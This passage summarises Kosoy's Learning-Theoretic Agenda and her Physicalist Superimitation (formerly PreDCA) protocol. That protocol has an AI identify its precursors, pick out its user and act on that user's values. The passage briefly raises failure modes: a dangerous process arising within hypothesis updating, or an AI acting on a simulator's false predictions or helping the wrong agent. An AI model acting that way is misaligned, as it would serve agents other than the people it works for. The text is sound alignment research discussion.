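In a discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy also conceded that one of her conjectures about utility functions was "obviously false" as stated. If a policy is optimal for a utility function and never takes a certain action, it remains optimal when the function is changed to be zero after that action. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour may therefore be unable to tell the two utility functions apart. Kosoy suggested possible repairs.

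### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's most ambitious use for the theory is Physicalist Superimitation, formerly called PreDCA (for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a "hypothesized alignment protocol" for an AI that reliably learns its user's values and acts on them. The protocol uses the bridge transform to determine which programs are running, and g to identify which of them are agents and infer their utility functions. The AI first looks in each hypothesis for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing. For example, a programmer is a precursor if the AI's code wouldn't have run had the programmer's policy been never to launch it. The AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a precursor is probably a simulator. It then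 picks out the user, perhaps as the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI, and acts on the utility function the user had before the AI could influence them.

If the learning conjectures failed, the definition of a precursor would still make sense, though it has a separate problem. A hypothesis in which the programmer is certain to launch the AI contradicts the supposition that they don't, so Kosoy suggests also considering less specific versions of the hypothesis. The steps that rely on the AI having the right hypothesis would lose support. When a reader worried that a dangerous process might arise inside the procedure that updates the AI's hypotheses, Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, "as a mathematical fact (if not proved then at least conjectured)". Without that fact, the AI might help the wrong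 agent or act on a simulator's false predictions. Kosoy's later view that hypotheses about the physical universe aren't learnable in general suggests that this reply was already too optimistic, unless an agreement theorem or a good prior can make up for the lack of learnability.

If bounds held only for monotone losses, the AI would have a guarantee only for a distorted version of its user's values. Kosoy hopes to build a superintelligence with what is apparently the latest version of the protocol, computational superimitation, but only once the theory is "much, much more developed" and researchers have tested its assumptions extensively, both in theory and on scaled-down models. Her other condition is that other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause, so waiting for stronger evidence isn't feasible.
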